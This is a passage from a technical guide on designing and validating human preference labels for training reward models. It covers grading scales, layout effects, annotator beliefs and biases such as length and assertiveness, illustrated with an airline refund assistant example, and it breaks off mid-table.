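- "Much better" covers cases such as one correct output and one incorrect one.

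Even these definitions mix the strength of a preference with whether other people would agree, as in "a matter of personal preference". They also share the weakness that Whitfill and Slocum found in plain comparisons, because an annotator can choose "much better" whether the other response's error is trivial or dangerous.

The grades correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the outputs' helpfulness ratings, which supports reading the grades as differences in quality. But the same people gave the grades and the ratings, one after the other, so some of the correlation may come from their wanting to be consistent.

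Annotators agreed moderately on the original grades, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489 (weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones). Kappa rose to 0.878 after the filtering described earlier, but that filtering would raise kappa even among annotators who guess, so 0.489 better indicates how reliably people use the grades.

The researchers trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known answers. Some started directly from that language model, and others from a model already trained by regression to predict the helpfulness ratings.

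| Loss | From the language model | From the helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the grade | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The helpfulness model alone scored 93.0, close to the 92.7 of the best Bradley-Terry model trained from the language model. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels. However, the two kinds of model were not perfectly matched, because the regression models trained on the ratings for two passes, while the Bradley-Terry models trained for one pass on 6,766 pairs, with ties and disputed cases removed.

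The comparisons added information beyond the ratings. Starting from the helpfulness model, training on real comparisons raised the RewardBench score to 93.7, while training on comparisons derived from the ratings gave 92.9. Extrapolating the best model's weights raised the score to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 models on the benchmark at the time.

The evidence for the weighted loss is weaker than the table suggests. For each setting, the researchers reported whichever saved version of the model scored highest on RewardBench, the benchmark they also used for the comparison. Removing 42 prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench lowered the best model's score from 93.7 to 93.3, so differences of half a point may not mean much. The weighted loss also made almost no difference when they trained language models directly with DPO. Scores on the Arena Hard benchmark were 52.8 without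 grades, 52.6 with a margin and 52.9 with a weight, each with a margin of error of almost 3 points.

Wang and colleagues suggest that weighting works because slight preferences contain more errors. That explanation treats the grade as a measure of the annotator's confidence, although their guidelines define it mainly as a difference in quality. The grade can reflect both, because large differences in quality are easier to see. People in the three-day repeat study also repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones.

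### What changed in HelpSteer3-Preference

*HelpSteer3-Preference* used the same options on 40,476 pairs, over four times as many as the earlier project. More than 6,400 people took part, including specialists in science, programming and languages other than English. The earlier project had removed individual "neither" answers rather than whole pairs.

The averaged grades clustered around zero in the earlier dataset, but in most of the new dataset they had two peaks, near "better" in each direction.

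| Data | Annotation company | Source of prompts | Most common grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near 0 |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference*, general and science | Scale AI | WildChat | Near −2 and +2 |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference*, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near −2 and +2 |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference*, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | Near 0 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier because they came from an older collection. Neither reason explains the whole table, because Scale AI also supplied the annotators for the earlier dataset, and the code prompts came from the same collection as the multilingual ones. The company's training may have changed between projects, or code may produce larger differences in quality, but the published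 data aren't enough to tell.

"Much better" may mean different things in different parts of one dataset. A weighted loss, which Wang and colleagues used again, gives more influence to whichever group uses stronger grades.

### How many grades, and with what labels

Survey research supports offering a moderate number of options. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal Number of Response Categories in Rating Scales*, had 149 people rate a shop or restaurant on scales with 2 to 11 points and on a 101-point scale. Scales with two, three or four points had relatively poor reliability and validity. Results improved up to about seven points, and answers tended to become less consistent over time on scales with more than ten. A comparison with three grades in each direction and a tie has seven points, although judging two texts is a different task from rating a restaurant.

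Finer grades added little in simulations by Liu, Pan and colleagues, who trained smaller models on labels generated by an existing reward model. On RewardBench, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 76.7% with two answer options, 80.2% with a tie added, and 81.0% with "slightly better" in each direction added as well. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters improved from 82.4% to 85.8% with the tie and gained nothing from the extra grade. The simulated annotators met the method's main assumption by design, so finer grades from human annotators would probably help even less.

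Alwin and Krosnick found, in a study of survey reliability, that questions were more reliable when every point on the scale had a verbal label. In a preference task, the labels also need definitions, because "better" can have any of the three meanings.

### When annotators use the grades differently

Comparing two outputs cancels out an annotator's leniency, but not a tendency to choose strong answer options. One annotator may choose "much better" for most pairs, while another almost never does.

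Within-person normalization corrects for this by dividing each grade by the annotator's average grade, ignoring which response the grades favor. Suppose Ana averages 2.4 and Ben averages 1.2. Ana's "much better" becomes 3 / 2.4 = 1.25, and Ben's "better" becomes 2 / 1.2 = 1.67. Ben's milder grade now counts for more than Ana's, which is correct if they judged similar pairs and differ only in how they use the scale.

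If Ana judged pairs where one output was often badly wrong, her strong grades were accurate, and normalizing them would remove real information. The same problem arises when annotators work at different times. In *Llama 2*, the share of "negligibly better / unsure" labels increased sharply as the models improved, so an annotator who joined late would have seen closer pairs. Assigning pairs at random within each batch helps, as does giving everyone the same 10 or 20 reference pairs and using only those to normalize each annotator's grades.

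Normalization also can't distinguish someone who exaggerates from someone who cares more about the differences. It doesn't help either when one annotator uses the scale to grade quality and another uses it to grade confidence. *ResponseRank* (2025) avoids some of these problems by learning strength from outside signals that only need to be valid locally, not on one scale across the whole dataset.

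### Setting the number of grades from a pilot

For the airline task, the ranked criteria can define the grades. "Much better" would mean that the other output could make the passenger lose money, time or a legal right. "Better" would mean that the other output leaves out something the passenger needs, and "slightly better" would mean that the outputs differ only in clarity. As with the earlier pilot, the thresholds below are suggestions.

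A study can start with these three grades in each direction and keep a boundary between two neighbouring grades only if it passes two checks. First, when annotators see a pair again and choose the same output, they should also repeat the distinction between the grades more often than chance. Second, other annotators should choose the same output as the first annotator around 15 percentage points more often when the first annotator gave the stronger grade. Detecting that difference takes roughly 150 labels per grade, slightly more than the pilot's 400 ordinary labels would provide if the grades were equally common.

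Suppose the pilot gave these results:

| Grade | Labels | Other annotators who chose the same output |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 180 | 61% |
| Better | 140 | 78% |
| Much better | 80 | 81% |

If annotators also repeat the distinction between "slightly better" and "better", the developer should keep those grades separate. The 3-point difference between the top two grades is too small to distinguish from chance, so the developer should merge them and use two grades in the main collection. If neither distinction is reliable, the task should record only which output is better.

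Agreement among annotators can't show whether they are grading how much better one response is or how sure they are that it is better, so the pilot should include a few pairs that differ only by an obvious spelling mistake. If annotators call the correct version "much better", they are grading how sure they are, and a margin would be the wrong loss. The developer should also train a model that ignores the grades, and use a margin, weight or soft target only if a model trained that way is better at predicting other annotators' choices on new pairs.

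## Writing the question and laying out the screen

Once the definition, the answer options and the grades are settled, the developer of the airline task still has to decide whether the helpfulness question and the "good enough to send" question share a page, which output goes on the left, and what to tell annotators about the assistant. Experiments suggest that these seemingly minor choices can change the labels.

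### One task in five layouts

In the clearest experiment on layout, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (*Annotation Sensitivity*, 2023) randomly assigned 917 people in the United States to one of five versions of a task labelling tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Every version used the same 3,000 tweets, tutorial and definitions, and only the arrangement of the questions differed. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets, and three people labelled each tweet in each version.

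| Version | Arrangement | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both labels on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | Hate speech for all the tweets, then offensive language for all of them | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E | Offensive language for all the tweets, then hate speech for all of them | 59.0% | 31.8% |

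The share of offensive labels varied by 7.4 percentage points across versions, and the share of hate speech labels by 6.7. Because assignment was random, layout probably caused the larger differences. The smaller ones are less certain. Kern and colleagues report a t statistic of 5.93 for the 1.4-point difference in hate speech between versions B and C, but treating all the labels as independent gives only about 2.1, and accounting for several labels from the same person usually lowers it further.

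They also compared the majority label for each tweet across versions. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Different people worked on each version, as in Bansal and colleagues' comparison of formats, so some of this disagreement may not be due to layout.

Models trained on the labels also differed. For each version, the researchers trained BERT, an older language model, on the labels for 2,250 tweets and tested it on the other 750, using labels from all five versions. On offensive language, the model trained on version A had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases) of 77.2%, compared with 79.2 to 80.2% for the other four. Its predictions also agreed less with those of the other models (alpha of 0.68 to 0.75) than the other four models'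 predictions agreed with one another (0.86 to 0.90). For hate speech, balanced accuracy ranged from 68.1% (version C) to 70.4% (version B).

Models did no better on test labels from their own version than on labels from other versions. The source of the test labels mattered more. On labels from version A, models of offensive language scored below average, while models of hate speech got their highest scores. A developer who tests a model only on labels from one layout can't tell how much of the score depends on that layout.

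### What the five versions cannot separate

Version A produced the fewest labels of both kinds, for which there are at least two possible explanations. The hate speech button came first, so an annotator who stopped at the first label that fitted would have left "offensive language" unticked on hateful tweets. The results are consistent with this, since offensive labels were about 7 points lower than in versions B and C, while hate speech labels were only 1 to 3 points lower. But seeing the two labels together may also have led people to treat them as alternatives, although the task allowed both. Kern and colleagues say they should have included a sixth version with the buttons reversed. If button order was the cause, hate speech would probably have lost more labels in that version.

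In versions D and E, each question received fewer positive labels when it came second (54.4% vs. 59.0% for offensive language, and 31.8% vs. 33.5% for hate speech). Annotators may have grown tired and clicked "no" to finish sooner, or the first question may have changed how they judged the second. For example, ordinary swearing may seem mild to someone who has just searched 50 tweets for hate speech. The design can't distinguish these explanations, because the second question always falls in the second half of the session. Giving some annotators an unrelated labelling task first would distinguish them, since those annotators would be tired but wouldn't have seen the other question.

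The questions alternate in versions B and C, so fatigue should affect both questions about equally. In these versions, order made a difference of 1.4 points for hate speech and 0.3 for offensive language, which might suggest that fatigue matters more than order. However, Kern and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which annotators labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

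These layouts seem to have changed how readily people said yes. Like leniency, such a shift largely cancels out in a comparison, but not in the airline question about whether an output is good enough to send.

### Why repeating one design hides the problem

Having the same annotators repeat the same task doesn't reveal a layout effect. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) showed this with AI annotators in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*. Seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 4, labelled the same 3,000 tweets three times under each of 12 task designs. The designs varied in whether the two questions appeared together, in either order, or separately, whether tweets appeared one or six at a time, and whether the models had to give a confidence score.

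When the design stayed the same, median agreement between runs was 0.91 (Fleiss' kappa). When the design changed, median agreement for the same model was 0.76 (Cohen's kappa). The comparison probably understates the drop, because the second figure uses the majority label from three runs, which should be steadier than the label from a single run.

To see why repetition misses this, think of an annotator's tendency to say yes as a sum:

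tendency = content of the item + effect of the design + error on that occasion

Repeating the task under one design changes only the last term. High agreement between repetitions shows that this term is small, but it doesn't measure the design's effect, which is the same each time. In the AI labels, the estimated share of offensive tweets had a standard deviation of 0.36 points between runs and 5.6 points between designs. The table adds each source of variation to the 95% margin of error for that share.

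| Sources of variation included | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Sampling of tweets only | ±1.5 points |
| Also repeated runs | ±1.6 points |
| Also task design | ±11.1 points |
| Also choice of model | ±12.8 points |

More tweets or more runs would reduce only the first two sources. The repeats in the airline pilot have the same limitation, except that swapping the positions tests one part of the design. The framing test described earlier tests another part, the wording.

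AI annotators are a poor substitute for people when testing a screen. Reiter and colleagues found that asking both questions together raised the share of offensive labels from AI annotators by 2.7 points, but it lowered the share from Kern's human annotators by 6.0 points. Presenting six tweets at once raised the share of hate speech labels for three models and lowered it for four. Asking for confidence raised the offensive share by 2.3 points. AI annotators' labels also varied 1.4 to 1.9 times as much between designs as people's did, although the two groups did not use the same designs.

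### Wording a question to suit the algorithm

Developers can also write a question so that annotators answer in the way the learning algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this on sequences of actions, where there are two main accounts of what people judge. The first is partial return, the sum of the rewards that the agent collects during the sequence:

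partial return = Σ r_t

The second is regret, the total cost of the agent's mistakes:

regret = Σ [V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t)]

Here V\*(s) is the expected total reward from situation s onward if the agent acts perfectly. Q\*(s, a) is the same total if the agent first takes action a and then acts perfectly. Partial return or regret can replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, so that a sequence is more likely to be preferred when its partial return is higher or its regret is lower.

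*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), which proposed the regret model, contrasts it with the partial return model using a lottery ticket. The ticket costs 2 and pays 100 one time in 100, so buying it loses 1 on average. Buying the ticket and winning has a partial return of 98, and not buying has 0, so the partial return model predicts that nearly everyone will prefer the purchase. But the purchase has a regret of 1 and not buying has 0, so the regret model predicts that 73% will prefer not buying.

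Participants in the 2025 study learned a grid game in which a vehicle gains and loses points, then compared pairs of paths. The researchers knew the points, so they could check which model predicted the choices and whether a reward function learned from those choices led to good driving. The three interventions were showing each path's partial return or regret on the screen, teaching people to calculate it, and changing only the question. The table shows whether choices moved significantly closer to the intended model.

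| Intervention | People per group | Toward partial return | Toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity on the screen | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage regret. In a follow-up game with random teleports, they asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to steer them toward a third model, based on expected outcomes. The shift toward that model was not significant, but the wording unintentionally moved choices significantly toward regret.

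The results of the smaller experiments may look more certain than they should. The statistical tests appear to compare individual choices, but these came from only nine or ten people, who made about 50 choices each.

### Better measurement, or people trained to fit?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue, with good reason, that their interventions change only how people express their values, not the values themselves. The word "prefer" leaves open whether a lucky gamble counts as good, so annotators have to decide for themselves. If the algorithm assumes partial return while an annotator penalizes the gamble, the algorithm will infer the wrong rewards. Specifying the question removes that mismatch, much as prescriptive guidelines do.

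But labels that fit the algorithm's assumption more closely are not necessarily better. People taught to calculate partial return followed the partial return model much more closely than the control group, yet the reward functions learned from their choices performed worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of the model. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves that choices which follow the model without noise may fail to identify a reward function with the right optimal behaviour, and teaching people to calculate partial return moves their choices toward that noiseless case.

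In the experiment with two games, people without special training also followed the regret model more closely than trained people followed partial return. This favours adapting the algorithm to people over training people to suit the algorithm.

The researchers could notice the failure only because they knew the true points. The airline developer doesn't know them, but has the pairs for which the person who wrote the definition has already chosen the better output. A new wording improves measurement if it raises annotators' agreement with those choices. If it only makes the reward model fit the labels better, annotators may just have become more predictable.

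Most language model training compares single outputs, where the two models differ little, but they do differ in longer conversations. For example, an assistant that guesses a passenger's fare type without asking makes a poor decision, even if the guess happens to be right and the outcome is good.

### What annotators believe about the system

The regret model assumes that the agent will act perfectly after each action, but annotators may expect something else. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace V\* and Q\* with the values that would apply if the agent behaved as the annotator imagines. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. An annotator who trusts the car will prefer the short road. If the trained car steers imperfectly, it could drive off the cliff because it learned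 from that preference.

In an experiment testing whether beliefs affect choices, people saw a video of a simulated car driving well, a video of it drifting and crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, with one faster and one more cautious drive in each pair. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious drives more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015, Cliff's delta = 0.31). With an effect of this size, a random person from the crash group would be more cautious than a random person from the good-driving group about two times in three. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

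The result depends on heavy filtering. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks and 138 entered the analysis, which used only answers they gave with extremely high confidence. The videos may have affected confidence, so the answers kept may not be comparable across groups.

Deciding what annotators should believe is harder. Dandekar and colleagues argue that annotators should judge by what the agent will be able to do after training, not by perfect behaviour. Their simulations varied how often the agent moved at random and the rate of random movement assumed in labelling. At three of the four noise levels, results were best when the two rates matched. At the other level, where noise was slight, labels based on a perfect agent gave better results.

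For the airline task, suppose an output says, "I've checked your booking and your refund is on its way." An annotator who thinks the assistant can access bookings may find this ideal, while one who knows it can't will see an invented claim. The instructions should therefore list what the assistant can and cannot do. Dandekar and colleagues also suggest showing annotators the current system's behaviour as training proceeds, which would keep their beliefs up to date but make early and late labels less comparable.

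People can also answer differently when they know their answers will train a system. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach a system the norms they wanted it to have.

### Notes and tools for annotators

Annotators who don't know the refund rules could look them up. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested how much such help improves a reward model. The same annotators checked three sets of pairs under different conditions, and the researchers added each set to the same starting data. The scores are averages across benchmarks.

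| What annotators had | Reward model score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new human labels (starting point) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two outputs | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and the qualities to look for | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also the full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | +3.2 |

A language model wrote the notes, which covered the type of task, how objective and controversial it was, the qualities a user would want and a guideline for that pair. The full protocol required a search engine to check factual claims and an AI assistant to check code by running it. Annotators had to make the final decision themselves.

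Each condition used different pairs, and reward models trained on the three sets beforehand already differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.7-point advantage of the notes over no help could therefore come from differences between the sets. The further 2.1 points from the full protocol are harder to explain that way.

Search tools help annotators judge correctness, the first criterion in the airline definition. Notes from a language model are riskier because they include advice on what to value. After reading a note that a stranded passenger wants reassurance, annotators may start to reward sympathy, which the definition excludes. Kern and colleagues similarly warn that annotators who review labels suggested by a language model may rely on the suggestions instead of judging for themselves. Giving annotators the airline's refund rules seems safer than giving them a model's opinion of what a good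 answer contains.

### Left and right, first and last

Recent studies find that people slightly favour one position. Wang and colleagues report a 5.1% difference in preference between the two positions in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, and suggest that the output people read second leaves a stronger impression. In *SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark of social skills whose annotators had to justify every preference, option B received 43.6% of votes and option A 39.2%, which gave B 52.7% of the votes that picked a side.

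If that difference comes entirely from position, it is equivalent to a reward gap of 0.11 in favour of B. Randomizing the positions makes an effect this small nearly harmless. For example, with a true gap of 1, the learned gap would still be 0.997. But if outputs from a new model always appear as option B, every comparison adds 0.11 in that model's favour.

Randomizing positions also makes the bias easy to measure. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalized models, shuffled the order of four outputs, so each position should have received 25% of the top ranks if position had no effect.

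Some biases arise when people don't read both outputs. To avoid this, *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) keeps only cases where programmers accepted the second of two code suggestions, since they might have accepted the first without looking at the second. The second suggestion therefore wins in every remaining case, so an AI judge that always picked it would score 100% unless someone reshuffled the order within each pair.

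Layout also includes when outputs appear on the screen. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site for comparing chatbots, lists faster replies and the opening words of an output among the factors that may sway votes. *Copilot Arena* (2025) waits until both code suggestions are complete before showing either. It also repeats the first line of the upper suggestion so that the two look alike, because a pilot indicated that a difference in appearance confused users.

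There is less evidence on how the order of items affects ratings. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator, after reading several highly subjective texts in a row, felt inclined to give the next ones lower subjectivity scores. This is one person's impression, though the paper cites similar effects in ratings of emotion, product reviews and hate speech. Similarly, an annotator who has just read five terrible refund explanations might decide that a mediocre one is good enough to send.

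### What to randomize, hold fixed and document

| Part of the airline task | Treatment | What to store |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the two outputs | Randomize for every pair | Which output was on the left |
| Order of the pairs | Randomize for every annotator | Each pair's place in the session, and the time spent on it |
| Order of "Yes" and "No" | Randomize between annotators, then keep it the same for each person | The order shown |
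| Definition, questions and answer options | Hold fixed within a round | The full text and a version number |
| Screens and timing | Hold fixed, and show both complete outputs at once | A screenshot of every screen |
| Description of the assistant's abilities | Hold fixed until the assistant changes | The text and its dates |
| Refund rules and search tools | Give everyone the same access | The sources each annotator opened |

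If AI annotators label part of the data, Reiter and colleagues recommend also recording the model version, prompt, temperature (the randomness setting) and number of items per prompt.

Keeping the layout fixed makes the labels comparable, but the layout then affects all of them. Kern and colleagues therefore suggest varying the structure of the task, and Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two reasonable designs on the same items. For the airline task, a randomly chosen group of annotators could answer the "good enough to send" question about each output on its own screen before comparing the two. The other annotators could answer it for both outputs after the comparison.

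With about 1,000 labels per layout, the difference in the share of "Yes" answers would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points or somewhat more. That sample is large enough to detect a shift as large as the biggest ones in the hate speech experiment. If the shares differ, the developer should report both, since the test doesn't show which layout is closer to the truth.

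## Checking the finished labels for validity

After collecting the airline labels, most developers would train a reward model on some of them and check how often it predicts the rest correctly. High accuracy on these held-out labels is reassuring, but it does not show that the labels measure helpfulness.

### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

Held-out labels come from the same annotators, question and screen as the training labels, so they have the same faults. Suppose annotators choose the longer output on 70% of pairs, whether or not it is more helpful, and the more helpful output is longer on 60% of pairs. The table compares a reward model that has learned only to score longer outputs higher with one that always scores the more helpful output higher.

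| Reward model | Matches held-out labels | Picks the more helpful output |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the longer output | 70% | 60% |
| Prefers the more helpful output | 54% | 100% |

A developer who relies on held-out accuracy would choose the first model. Low accuracy is more informative than high accuracy, because labels that no model can predict better than chance may be mostly noise.

Some teams test the language models that result from training with a reward model. In 2024, LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* described an experiment in which nine reward models each picked outputs for 8,000 prompts. The Chatbot Arena team trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model's choices, and visitors to the site then compared the trained models in 12,190 votes. This tests whether a reward model leads to a language model that people prefer, but the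 result still depends on preference votes. If visitors are too easily swayed by confident outputs, a reward model that overrates those outputs will do well.

Evidence of validity has to come from outside the original labels. The table lists five tests and the failures a developer might see in the airline data.

| Test | Data needed | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the construct | The definition, the outputs and an independent check for errors | A false refund deadline barely affects the labels |
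| Agreement with other measures | Judgements of the same pairs in another format or by refund specialists | Two measures of helpfulness correlate weakly |
| Independence from what the definition excludes | The length, tone and formatting of each output, and pairs that differ only in these | Annotators favour the more confident version of the same facts |
| Equal functioning across groups | Each annotator's group, and pairs with known answers | Equally careful groups choose differently on one kind of pair |
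| Prediction of later outcomes | Records of what passengers did next | Passengers who get the preferred output do no better |

### Coverage

Labels can measure a preference for a quality only if the outputs in a pair differ in that quality. If both outputs always state the refund rules correctly, the labels cannot measure how much annotators care about correctness.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use "measurable preferences" to mean the ways in which a dataset's paired outputs differ. To find them, they convert each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. They then break down the difference with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each input using only a few features. The autoencoder has 32 features for each dataset, and about four are active for a typical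 pair. A language model reads examples of each feature and gives it a name.

The method, which a developer can run before paying for any labels, shows that the way outputs differ depends heavily on where they come from. PRISM and a newer dataset, Community Alignment, both asked annotators to hold conversations about values. PRISM's outputs came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether they engage with the prompt. Community Alignment's outputs came from one model that was asked for four outputs with diverse values, and they differ more in content, such as whether they discuss environmental issues.

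A quality can also vary between outputs and still have little effect on the labels. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers score 900 outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked the same outputs for ten kinds of error. Six of the ten lowered the overall scores. Refusing a reasonable request lowered them most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the prompt lowered them much less. The other four were the rarest, so the study provides little evidence about how much they matter.

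Hosking and colleagues conclude that overall scores under-represent factuality. Factuality's low weight in these scores may be partly due to unreliable error checks. Annotators agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on Gwet's AC1, another measure of agreement beyond chance), and random error in a predictor makes its effect look smaller. Annotators may also care about factual accuracy but miss errors. For the airline task, the developer could have refund specialists mark the errors, then show annotators the marks on a sample of pairs. Annotators who then change their choices had missed the errors, while those who don't are giving correctness too little weight.

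### Agreement across formats: the multitrait-multimethod matrix

Two measures of helpfulness should agree, but it is hard to say how closely without a point of comparison. In 1959, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations between at least two constructs ("traits"), each measured in at least two ways ("methods").

Suppose the airline developer measures both helpfulness and warmth, which its definition of helpfulness excludes. Annotators rate every output on both qualities, and also choose the more helpful output and the warmer output in each pair. Each pair has four numbers: the difference in helpfulness ratings, the difference in warmth ratings, the share of annotators who find output A more helpful, and the share who find it warmer. The table shows invented correlations between these numbers across several hundred pairs, with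 the reliability of each measure in brackets.

| | Helpful, rating | Warm, rating | Helpful, comparison | Warm, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, rating | (0.80) | | | |
| Warm, rating | 0.60 | (0.80) | | |
| Helpful, comparison | 0.35 | 0.15 | (0.80) | |
| Warm, comparison | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.60 | (0.80) |

Labels for the same construct correlate at 0.35 across formats. Campbell and Fiske argued that this correlation should be well above zero and higher than the correlations between different constructs, both across formats (0.15) and within one format (0.60). It exceeds 0.15 but falls far short of 0.60. An output's advantage in rated helpfulness therefore predicts its advantage in rated warmth better than it predicts which output annotators call more helpful. Unreliable labels can't explain the low correlation, because measures with a reliability of 0.80 could correlate as highly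 as 0.80.

A simple model separates the sources. Suppose each number is the sum of a part due to the construct, a part due to the format and random error, and that these parts are independent except that the two constructs correlate at c. With the total variance set to 1,

same construct, different formats = construct's share = 0.35

different constructs, different formats = c × construct's share = 0.15

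different constructs, same format = c × construct's share + format's share = 0.60

The format's share is therefore 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45, and the construct's is 0.35, so these labels reflect the format more than the construct. The remaining 0.20 is random error.

If the 0.15 were 0.30 instead, the format's share would fall to 0.30, but helpfulness and warmth would correlate at 0.86, so annotators would barely be distinguishing between them. The developer would then need a clearer definition more than a different format.

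The matrix can mislead because of how annotators are assigned to formats and questions. When a different set of workers handles each format, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, differences between the workers look like effects of the format. When one person answers both questions on the same screen, their general impression of the output can affect both answers.

Hosking and colleagues found signs of such an impression. They showed annotators some outputs that a model had written for a different prompt, and instructed them to judge facts regardless of the request. Annotators reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these outputs, although being off topic should not have made them less factual. Overall scores also correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error when the same people had just checked for errors. A developer can reduce this problem by randomly assigning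 each annotator to one of the four questions and having several annotators answer each question for each pair.

### Assertiveness, length and style

Annotators can miss errors in confident writing. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues told language models of the time to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid these instructions from the annotators. The researchers themselves also checked about 60 outputs of each kind for factual errors.

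| Tone | Annotators' error rate | Researchers' error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Annotators reported more than half as many factual errors as the researchers found in cautious outputs, but only about one-eleventh as many in assertive outputs. The researchers' rates have margins of error of around 10 points, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. Still, annotators reported errors at a lower rate in assertive outputs, and nothing suggests that the true error rate was lower too. An output that confidently gives the wrong deadline for an airline refund could easily win a comparison.

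Overall quality scores also correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. This correlation is harder to interpret because better outputs may sound more assertive. Annotators preferred longer outputs, but only until the outputs became repetitive.

Those findings concern models from 2023 and a few qualities that the researchers chose in advance. Movva and colleagues instead let their method find the features that predict labels in seven datasets, after removing prompts with objectively correct answers. To keep length from standing in for everything else, they fitted

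P(A preferred) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

The table gives some of the effects on an output's chance of winning, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Feature of the output | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice without asking a clarifying question | +7 |
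| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Slang or informal language | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

Together, the features predicted labels with an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the full text reached 0.766. So a short list of describable features accounts for much of what a reward model can learn from these labels. In Community Alignment, where some annotators explained their choices, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one feature active for the pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

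An association like this doesn't prove that annotators were biased. Three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators described themselves as politically centre or left, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the −34. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompts. The labels may be sensible, but a reward model trained on them could still learn to penalize sustainability even when a user asks about it.

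Whether a feature counts as a fault also depends on what the labels are for. When one output in Chatbot Arena refused a harmful request and the other complied, visitors overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. Those votes may accurately record what the visitors wanted, but they are a poor guide to safe behaviour. A small reward model trained on them scored 8.9% on the safety part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, where guessing would score 25%. After the researchers reversed the 1,000 labels on which the refusal feature was strongest, the score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere. Because the voters had not necessarily made a mistake, reversing their votes is a policy decision, and a developer who does it should document it as one.

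Preferences also conflict between datasets. Flippant jokes raised an output's predicted win rate on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. A developer who mixes these datasets combines judgements made by different standards, even if the chosen output has the label "better" in every dataset.

For the airline labels, a regression on length would be hard to interpret because complete answers are usually longer. An experiment gives a clearer result. The developer can write two versions of a refund explanation, one plain and one more confident, longer or more heavily formatted. Both contain the same facts, so they are equally helpful by the definition. If annotators have to choose one version in each of 200 such pairs, and more than 57% of their choices favour one style, chance is an unlikely explanation.

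### What annotators disagree about

An average effect can hide opposite preferences among annotators. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined individual labels from MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators preferred different outputs and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

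The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Likely cause of the dispute | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
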